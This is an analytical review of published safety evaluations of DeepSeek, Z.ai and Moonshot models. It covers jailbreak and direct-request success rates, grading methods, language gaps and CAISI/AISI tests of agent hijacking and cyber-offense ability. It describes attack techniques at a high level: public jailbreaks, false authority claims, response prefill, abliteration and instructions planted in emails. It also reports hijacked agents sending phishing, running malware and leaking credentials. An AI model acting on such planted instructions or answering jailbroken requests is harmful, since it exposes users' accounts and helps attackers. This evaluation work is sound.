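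Ying and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's models are robust to direct requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks. This describes V3 well, which gave unsafe answers to between 4.5% and 21.1% of direct requests, depending on category and language, and to 95% or more of jailbroken requests in most categories. But R1 was not robust to direct requests in English, giving unsafe answers to 54% to 69% of them.

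The same study found very large differences between Chinese developers' models. On the jailbreak set, Tencent's Hunyuan averaged only 1.9% unsafe answers, while V3's rate was about 67 percentage points above the average for the other Chinese non-reasoning models. Hunyuan was available only as a hosted service, so a filter may partly explain its low rate. Even so, a model's Chinese origin does not determine how it responds to jailbreaks.

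Results for newer DeepSeek models come from the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University. The team wrote 120 new requests in the style of HarmBench, so that developers could not have trained their models on them, and added 96 jailbreaks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Weights | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
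| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | open | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | open | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | open | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | open | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | open | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | closed | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | closed | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 26.7% | 30.2% |
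| Grok 3 mini | closed | 50.0% | 76.0% |

DeepSeek's models seem to have become more resistant to jailbreaks over 2025, but they refused direct requests about as often as before. The report's summary suggests that open-weight reasoning models may be more vulnerable than others, but its figures only weakly support that claim. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was among the safest models tested. Among proprietary models, xAI's Grok 3 mini did worse than any DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3.1.

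### How the grader changes the result

A model that must not explain paper aeroplanes might answer a request for folding instructions like this: "Good gliders depend on balance and symmetry. Choose a suitable sheet, fold it carefully along the right lines, and adjust the wings until it flies well."

A grader that counts every non-refusal as a success gives this answer full marks. The FlagEval team used the StrongREJECT rubric, which asks whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

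(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The answer sounds knowledgeable but never says where to fold. If a grader rates it 0 for specific and 0.5 for convincing, it scores

(1 − 0) × (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

A model that answered 100 requests this way would have an attack success rate of 100% if every non-refusal counted as a success, 25% under the rubric, and zero if only scores above 0.5 counted. The FlagEval team's category scores are all multiples of 5%, as pass-or-fail marks on 20 requests would produce, so the team probably used some cut-off.

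In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the full R1 and V3 for China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. They asked risky questions in Chinese (about 460, judging from the percentages) and recorded refusals and harmful answers separately. R1 refused 67.6% of the questions and V3 refused 59.8%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would therefore give success rates of 32% and 40%, but Zhang and colleagues rated none of R1's answers and only 0.4% of V3's as harmful.

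Neither the refusal rate nor the harm rate is a satisfactory measure here. An answer can be harmless without being a refusal, for example if it argues against the premise of a question. The harm measure looks too lenient, because the paper includes an exchange in which R1 suggests ways to practise age discrimination but reports a harm rate of zero for R1 on discrimination. R1's true harm rate is therefore probably between 0% and 32%.

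Graders can also mistake disapproval for refusal. In one answer that Arrieta and colleagues reproduce, R1 calls the request deeply unethical but then lists methods. A grader that searched for disapproving phrases would count that as a refusal. The pattern seems to be common. The FlagEval team used GPT-4.1 mini to assess R1's reasoning and answers on harmful requests, and found that R1 recognised the request as controversial every time but still gave enough detail to be potentially harmful in 32% of cases.

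Ying and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-VL2, a model that accepts images, and found that it often replied to jailbreaks with strings of repeated words or symbols. Their automated grader marked these replies as safe, so a model can be rated safe because it is too weak to give a coherent answer.

Reported harmfulness rates for the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 vary widely because studies differ in their grading and requests. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a paper on training data for reasoning models, reports a rate of 30.5% on HarmBench. The GPT and DeepSeek study reports 40.9% for direct requests from the same benchmark. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports 66.0% on a different set of requests.

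### Chinese and English

In Ying and colleagues' bilingual test, R1 refused far less often in English than in Chinese. The table gives the share of direct requests that received an unsafe answer. The team left out a fifth category, on specialised services such as medical advice, because grading it would have required experts.

| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
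| Violating "core socialist values" | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringing others' rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

The reported average gap of 21.7 percentage points between the languages combines a gap of about 40 points for R1 with one of less than 4 points for V3. For commercial misconduct, V3 actually did slightly better in English. The average is therefore far from either model's gap, and DeepSeek's models do not share a language gap of that size.

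Ying and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's safety training does not carry over well from one language to another. This is plausible for R1, but V3 does not show a similarly large gap between English and Chinese, which counts against any explanation that should apply to both models. Such explanations include that DeepSeek neglected English in general, that the English translations were more provocative than the Chinese originals, and that a filter on DeepSeek's servers mainly catches Chinese text.

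In the table, R1's average is 49 points worse than V3's in English but only 13 points worse in Chinese, possibly because R1 reasons less in Chinese. In the study that included the 200-request HarmBench test, R1 also answered questions about cultural values. It usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning in English but often none in Chinese. If R1 also skips its reasoning when it gets a harmful request in Chinese, it would behave more like V3. But questions about cultural values are very different from harmful requests, so this is only a guess. Checking whether R1 reasoned before each of its answers would test it.

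The gap between Chinese and English nearly disappears under jailbreaks. Attacks on R1 typically succeeded 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English, and attacks on V3 reached 100% in some categories in both languages.

The language of a test therefore strongly affects how often R1 complies with direct harmful requests. HarmBench is in English, so studies that use it may overstate how readily R1 complies with such requests from its Chinese users. But a Chinese developer that tested only in Chinese could miss most of the problem.

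### Did reasoning training weaken R1's refusals?

Unlike V3, R1 went through DeepSeek's main reasoning training. If that training weakened refusals, R1 should do worse than V3. The studies disagree on whether it does.

| Test | Measure | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, direct, English | unsafe answers | 12.9% | 62.2% |
| Ying and colleagues, direct, Chinese | unsafe answers | 9.3% | 22.5% |
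| 200 HarmBench requests, direct | harmful answers | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| 200 HarmBench requests, jailbroken | harmful answers | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, direct | StrongREJECT score | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, jailbroken | StrongREJECT score | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese | questions not refused | 40.2% | 32.4% |

The table omits Ying and colleagues' jailbreak results because they published them as a chart, but V3 generally did worse than R1 in them too. Under jailbreaks, R1 was safer than V3 in two tests and slightly less safe in one. On direct requests, R1 did much worse than V3 in English on Ying and colleagues' test, moderately worse on HarmBench, and no worse on FlagEval's test.

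Model versions may explain part of the disagreement. The FlagEval team tested updates that DeepSeek released in March and May 2025, while Ying and colleagues ran their test soon after the original release of R1. The kind of request matters too. In the 200-request test, R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3, and half of that difference came from 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. R1 answered 13 of these and V3 answered one. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's own paper, also gives R1 a lower HarmBench safety score than V3, but attributes R1's result to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. Copyright cannot explain the gap in the 200-request test, which contained no such requests.

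Zhang and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about risky content. R1 answered 71.4% correctly, against 84.2% for V3, although it refused risky questions more often. Both results can hold because recognising a problem in a quiz and refusing to help with it are different skills. The format may also have lowered R1's score. When asked whether a man who posted evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines was inciting secession, R1 restated China's position on the South China Sea and did not pick an option.

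Even where R1 clearly did worse, reasoning training is only one possible explanation. DeepSeek also gave R1 its own harmlessness training, so the two models learned to refuse differently. R1 also produces much more text, which gives a grader more chances to find something harmful if it reads the reasoning as well as the answer. The FlagEval team found harmful material in the reasoning behind 6.7% of R1's replies even when the final answer was safe.

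Ying and colleagues attribute R1's disadvantage relative to V3 to its showing users its reasoning, but their own data do not fit this explanation well. Visible reasoning may help attackers refine their prompts, as KELA argued, but not someone who asks a direct question once. R1's disadvantage should therefore be greatest under jailbreaks, yet R1 did better than V3 under them.

Models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which can answer with or without reasoning, allow a cleaner test of reasoning's effect because the weights stay the same. In FlagEval's test of DeepSeek-V3.1, direct requests succeeded about as often with reasoning on (32 of 120) as with it off (34 of 120). Successful jailbreaks fell from 33 to 24 out of 96 with reasoning on, a drop that could be chance. Reasoning raised the success rate of direct requests from 12.5% to 30.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and from 18.3% to 32.5% for Google's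 Gemini 2.5 Flash. It cut Gemini's jailbreak success rate from 75.0% to 33.3%, while Qwen's rose slightly.

A newer study, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), found much smaller effects when it compared the two modes in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two smaller Qwen3 models. Refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The difference from FlagEval's results may be due to the models tested, the measures used, or both. A model that refuses equally often in both modes could still give more specific answers when it reasons, and only a rubric like StrongREJECT would detect the change. In the 2026 study, reasoning mainly affected how one of the Qwen models refused, with fewer bare refusals and more ethical explanations.

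These experiments test how reasoning before answering affects a model's responses, but not whether learning to reason weakened its refusals in the first place. *OpenThoughts* addresses that question more closely, reporting that training Qwen2.5 models on examples of worked reasoning weakened their existing safety training. The 7-billion-parameter model received no safety examples during this process, so reasoning training can erode refusals when a developer does nothing to protect them.

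R1 was trained from V3-Base, an untuned base model with little refusal behavior to lose. DeepSeek therefore had to teach R1 to refuse more or less from scratch, and R1's refusal behavior depended heavily on how much safety training DeepSeek chose to add.

More safety training might have made R1 safer with little loss of reasoning ability. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* includes results for the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 after further training with a safety method called SafePath. The model's attack success rate fell from 66.0% to 25.6% on the direct requests in StrongREJECT, and from 64.4% to 32.8% on a set of jailbreaks. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition barely changed, from 50.0% to 48.8%, though its coding results were mixed. A small distilled model may not be a reliable guide to the full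 R1.

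## Evaluations by government institutes

The academic studies mostly tested models as chatbots. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that also tested DeepSeek's models as agents, and reported that they were much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, have since examined newer models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, with more mixed results. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted most of the jailbreaks and hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, but it refused none of the tasks that involved writing code to break into software.

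CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which advertised the DeepSeek results as a victory for American AI. Some critics have therefore asked whether the evaluations serve a political purpose.

### 94% against 8%

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It ran 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. For the jailbreak test, it used a common jailbreaking technique to make overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 answered 94% of the requests, while the American reference models answered 8%.

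NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two presumably did no better. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives ranges: 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the American ones, on requests that included phishing and malware. These don't quite fit NIST's figures, because a range covering all three DeepSeek models should start at 94%. TechRepublic may have used a different measure from the same evaluation. In both sources the gap is more than 80 percentage points, which is too large for ordinary grading errors to explain.

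The 94% figure is specific to this attack and these requests. The FlagEval team in Beijing, using its own jailbreaks and a stricter grader, got 39.6% for the same model. NIST's summary also does not include a compliance rate without the jailbreak, so it is unclear how many of the requests R1-0528 would have answered anyway.

The most informative of the American results would be the one for gpt-oss, because it is an open-weight model like DeepSeek's. NIST's summary combines the American models into one figure, but that figure still sets a limit. If 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss cannot have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything:

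(32 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8

TechRepublic's range would put it at 12% or lower. Both limits assume that CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test. The FlagEval team did test the larger version of gpt-oss, and none of the team's 96 jailbreaks worked. These results suggest that an open-weight model can be much harder to jailbreak than R1-0528, at least for an attacker who only writes prompts and doesn't change the weights.

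### Hijacked agents

CAISI also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the data they read. According to NIST, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and leaked users' login credentials.

Like Enkrypt's "11 times", the ratio means little without the underlying rates, some of which appear in press reports. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported how often attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails, and TechRepublic reported how often R1 tried to pass on one-time two-factor login codes.

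| Test | DeepSeek model | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Agent hijacked into sending phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | GPT-5: 0% | Cybernews |
| Agent hijacked into trying to send out two-factor codes | R1: 37% | 4% | TechRepublic |
| Hijacking, average over attacks | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | not given | NIST |

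The hijacking rates are high enough to matter to anyone who lets such an agent read their email, but the table doesn't show how gpt-oss did. NIST compares R1-0528 with American "reference" models on jailbreaking and with "frontier" models on hijacking, so the hijacking comparison may leave out gpt-oss and GPT-5-mini.

The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, an article about a Stanford analysis, reports the 12-fold figure as a jailbreaking result, though it comes from tests of the other kind of attack. By coincidence, the figure is nearly right for jailbreaking too, since 94% is about 12 times 8%.

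Another test showed a much smaller difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals. CAISI, AISI and the security company Gray Swan took part in a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. CAISI reported that participants hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2.0% on GPT-5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and one of Amazon's models (5.8%) did worse than DeepSeek.

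These rates count individual attempts by people who were still experimenting, so they are not comparable with the 48% and 37% in the table. The order of the models is more useful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the five best places, and CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation used American models from only those two companies. If CAISI had compared DeepSeek with Google's or Amazon's models, the gap might have been much smaller or even reversed.

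### A mixed result for GLM-5.2

CAISI's next evaluations of Chinese models focused on topics other than safeguards. Its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption, and its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered safeguards again and described the tests in more detail than the 2025 summary did.

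Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, with overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own rented servers. It used a compressed version because that seems to be the one Z.ai offers to users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check the set-up. CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models but left the American models' filters on, so it did not compare their safeguards under the same conditions.

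The cyber test consisted of 30 single-message requests on subjects such as developing attack code, sabotage and evading security software. CAISI gave each one a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many questions about hacking also come from people who defend computer systems. It put the requests to each model first without a jailbreak and then with one. Other AI models graded the answers, and CAISI counted only answers graded as fully compliant.

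CAISI chose the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks for each model. This is a less demanding test than Cisco's, in which the algorithm could look for a different jailbreak for every request. For example, if each of CAISI's jailbreaks worked on only one of the 30 requests, and no two worked on the same one, its method would give an attack success rate of 3%, even though an attacker who could try every jailbreak on every request would get 100%.

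Picking the best jailbreak can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. If all 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 10% and their results were independent, chance alone would be expected to raise the best one's measured rate to about 22% on a test of 30 requests. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did so in its hijacking test but does not mention doing so for jailbreaks.

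Despite this possible bias, GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 alongside it and concluded that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models. Since those two models are also newer than R1-0528, GLM-5.2's resistance was not simply a result of its being newer.

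GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI has kept these questions private and checked only whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct. It calls the questions "sensitive", whereas it designed the cyber requests to be openly malicious. A higher answer rate is a sign of weaker safeguards, but it might also mean that Z.ai is more willing to let its model discuss legitimate science.

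CAISI tested hijacking with its private benchmark, HijackEval, in which an agent works with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. It hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of the three kinds of data, making 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks and another set to measure that attack. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

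Developers can prepare a model for attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. Its earlier tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown the need for this step. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The search was narrower than the public-attack test, covering one malicious task hidden in one kind of data, with five runs, but it shows that GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks overstates its security.

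### When a jailbreak makes the answer worse

CAISI found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, even though a jailbreak is meant to get more out of a model. To measure detail, CAISI listed relevant keywords for each request and calculated the percentage that appeared in the answer. For the question about folding a paper aeroplane, the list might include "centre crease", "nose", "wing" and "fold in half".

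A jailbreak can raise the compliance rate and lower the average detail at the same time. Suppose that a model gets ten forbidden questions about paper aeroplanes. Asked plainly, it refuses eight and gives two good answers, each with 80% of the keywords. The average detail is

(8 × 0% + 2 × 80%) / 10 = 16%

With a jailbreak, the model refuses only six, but its four answers are vague and contain 20% of the keywords each:

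(6 × 0% + 4 × 20%) / 10 = 8%

The model now answers twice as many questions, but the person who wants to build an aeroplane learns less.

This might happen for at least two reasons. A jailbreak usually disguises the request, for instance by setting it in a story, so the model has to write a story as well as an answer. It may keep to the story and leave out the folding instructions, or lose track of the original question. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reported this effect in earlier models, where jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make it less capable.

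The other possible reason is that the jailbreak itself causes refusals. A developer can train a model to recognise well-known public jailbreaks. The model may then give a partial answer to a plain question but refuse outright when the same question comes with one of those jailbreaks.

CAISI doesn't establish which of these happened with GLM-5.2. Comparing only the answers that were not refusals could show which. If those also became less detailed, the disguise probably made the answers worse. If they stayed the same and only the number of refusals rose, Z.ai probably trained the model to recognise the jailbreaks.

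The distinction matters to an attacker, who could keep looking for a jailbreak that degrades the answers less. It matters less if the attacker has the weights, because they can edit out the refusals (a technique called "abliteration") and ask without a jailbreak. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Hacking tasks without refusals

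GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when CAISI gave it hacking tasks instead of questions about hacking. CAISI used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests how well models write exploits, or programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Each task provides a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model has to write the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

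Ten tasks is a very small sample. Even if GLM-5.2 generally refused 31% of such tasks, it would complete a set of ten without a refusal about once in 40 tries. However, the two institutes' other results support the same conclusion.

The results of the two cyber tests probably differ because CAISI worded the requests differently. The 30 questions each stated a malicious purpose, while the ExploitBench tasks state none and resemble the ordinary work of a security researcher. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber attacks when the request mentions no malicious aim. Any sensible attacker would leave that aim out, but a model that refused all such work would also be useless to the people who find and fix security flaws. It is therefore debatable whether GLM-5.2 failed this test or Z.ai chose different limits from those of its American competitors.

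In July 2026, AISI published tests of how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could carry out cyber attacks. It also reported that the models' safeguards had largely failed to impede the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

AISI did not report a refusal rate because it was measuring what the models could do, and refusals interfered with that. A model that refused a task on 80% of independent attempts would comply at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. Such refusals would do little to stop an attacker who runs the model privately, because nobody else would see the repeated requests.

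The risk from the missing refusals depends on what the models can do. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also used "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5.

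Overall, AISI put the two models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. It treats this lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download similar abilities without the safeguards. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers, since AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

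UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the most capable American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

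In the attack simulation The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that someone with initial access to a small, weakly defended company network could direct Kimi K3 to attack it without further human help. They noted that the simulation has no active defenders and contains a route that its designers left open on purpose.

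The Kimi K3 assessment provides little evidence about whether American models have better safeguards. The institutes switched off the filters around the American models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do, and they did not report how often the public versions would have blocked the same tasks. They published the assessment on 23 July 2026, after Moonshot had released the model but before the planned release of its weights, and said that how the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

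Newer institute results have also been about capability. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that NIST considered Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and about four months behind leading American systems. The article also reported that the security firm Irregular had tested GLM-5.3 on offensive tasks and that the model refused none of them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers only OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards disabled. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in late November its web page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news and updates.

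### Political purpose

The press release for the 2025 evaluation gave readers reason to suspect bias. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI "dominates", and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI did the evaluation because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to test frontier models from China. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes both assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. These duties give it an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models are worse.

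Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who welcomed the findings, saying the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

Winsome Marketing's *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a marketing company's blog post, argued that Lutnick's language and the timing, in what it called election season, made it impossible to read the evaluation as purely technical. The point about timing is weak, since the United States held no presidential or congressional general election that autumn. The point about language is fair, but the post conceded that the findings could still be correct. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made a similar objection to the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed a steady gap between American and Chinese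 models where CAISI claimed a growing one. That dispute is about capability rather than safeguards.

A political motive could affect which models CAISI compares, which tests it runs and which results it puts in the headline, even if it invents no numbers. In 2025, for example, the only American developers it included were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models tend to be among the most robust. Cybernews raised a similar point about cost. CAISI's claim that an American model was 35% cheaper to use rested on comparing V3.1 with one small model, GPT-5-mini. CAISI defended the choice by saying that the two models performed similarly.

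CAISI has not published its 30 cyber requests, its biology questions or HijackEval, so outsiders cannot check whether the requests were reasonable or the grading was fair. Keeping tests private is reasonable because developers can train their models on public ones, deliberately or by accident. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro roughly matched the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report but fell behind on others, including two that CAISI described as uncontaminated. CAISI also stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them for their results. If that statement is accurate, it answers the charge that CAISI picked convenient tests.

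CAISI's later publications are hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply wants to make Chinese models look bad. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its finding from the previous year. In its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed" and highlighted its resistance to attacks. CAISI has also looked for flaws in American products, and OpenAI credits it with finding a way to bypass the protections of one of OpenAI's agents about 50% of the time. Even in 2025, CAISI took its headline figures from R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that did best on security, although it could have used a worse one.

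The strongest support for CAISI's jailbreak result comes from the FlagEval team in Beijing, which has no stake in American dominance. It also found R1-0528 much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or gpt-oss, though its jailbreak rate for DeepSeek was far lower than CAISI's. The hijacking result has weaker outside support, because DeepSeek V3.1 finished only a few percentage points behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the public competition, and ahead of Google's.

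## Tests of 2026 models by non-profits and Chinese evaluators

Non-profit groups tested some of the same 2026 models as CAISI and AISI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made plainly, but answered almost all of them when FAR.AI used a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, although it had refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. In both cases the refusal rate depended on how the evaluator asked. Chinese organisations have also tested these developers' models, but only some measured refusals.

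### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under three attacks

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused all of them when FAR.AI asked directly. *Security Stress Test* also gives results for three kinds of attack. Two of them require control of the system message, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before its customers start typing.

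| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | the user's prompt | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | the prompt and the system message | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill | the prompt, the system message and the start of the model's reply | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area of harm. FAR.AI says low-skill attackers could carry them out, but the times they took are presumably those of its own staff, and a beginner might need longer for the second and third attacks.

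The 100% in the first row is a stronger result than Cisco's 100% for R1, because FAR.AI used one fixed text for all of its requests, while Cisco's algorithm could look for a different jailbreak for each one. Somebody else had shared the text on social media as a jailbreak for V4-Pro's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. KELA had similarly found in January 2025 that a jailbreak from 2023 worked on R1.

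FAR.AI doesn't say how many requests it used, but 99.6% gives a clue. A single failure rounds to that figure only if there were between 223 and 285 requests, and a larger number of failures would need more requests still. So if 99.6% is a share of all requests, there were at least 223. Suppose that V4-Pro refused the same 223 requests when asked directly. The exact interval used earlier for Cisco's results then puts its true compliance rate on requests like these somewhere between 0% and

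1 − 0.025^(1/223) ≈ 1.6%

An evaluator who stopped there would have ranked V4-Pro among the safest models in the world. GPT-5 looked no better on the FlagEval team's direct requests, of which it answered 4.2%, but it also resisted all 96 of that team's jailbreaks. (The two sets of requests were different, so the figures give only a rough comparison.)

A model that refuses most forbidden questions when they are asked directly can recognise them in their plain form. A developer can achieve this by training the model on many such questions, but the model may learn nothing from them about disguised ones. Conversely, DeepSeek's models became harder to jailbreak in the FlagEval tests over 2025 but still answered nearly 30% of direct requests. Evaluators have to measure both refusal of direct requests and resistance to jailbreaks, because neither predicts the other well.

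FAR.AI also checked whether the jailbreaks made V4-Pro less capable, as CAISI's jailbreaks seem to have done to GLM-5.2. The jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, and FAR.AI describes the model's answers to the harmful requests as highly detailed.

FAR.AI doesn't explain how it graded the answers in this test, and it reports no results for other models, so its figures can't show that V4-Pro is easier to jailbreak than its rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

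*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Yucesoy and Erdogan, 2026) found V4-Pro less robust than Claude Opus 4.8, along with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, published the study on its blog, so it deserves the same caution as the security firms' reports.

FAR.AI presents its result as a warning about open-weight releases, because nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded. But FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek's hosted service, which DeepSeek can change at any time, and the most successful attack was a text that anyone could have found on social media. DeepSeek could have tested V4-Pro against that text before the release or blocked it on the API afterwards, but it did neither, and the model's open weights don't explain why.

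### Mindgard and Moonshot

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Mint, which summarised a BBC report, the models' output then covered biological weapons and assassinations, and included recommendations and further ideas. Mindgard didn't check whether the information would work. It also said that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there.

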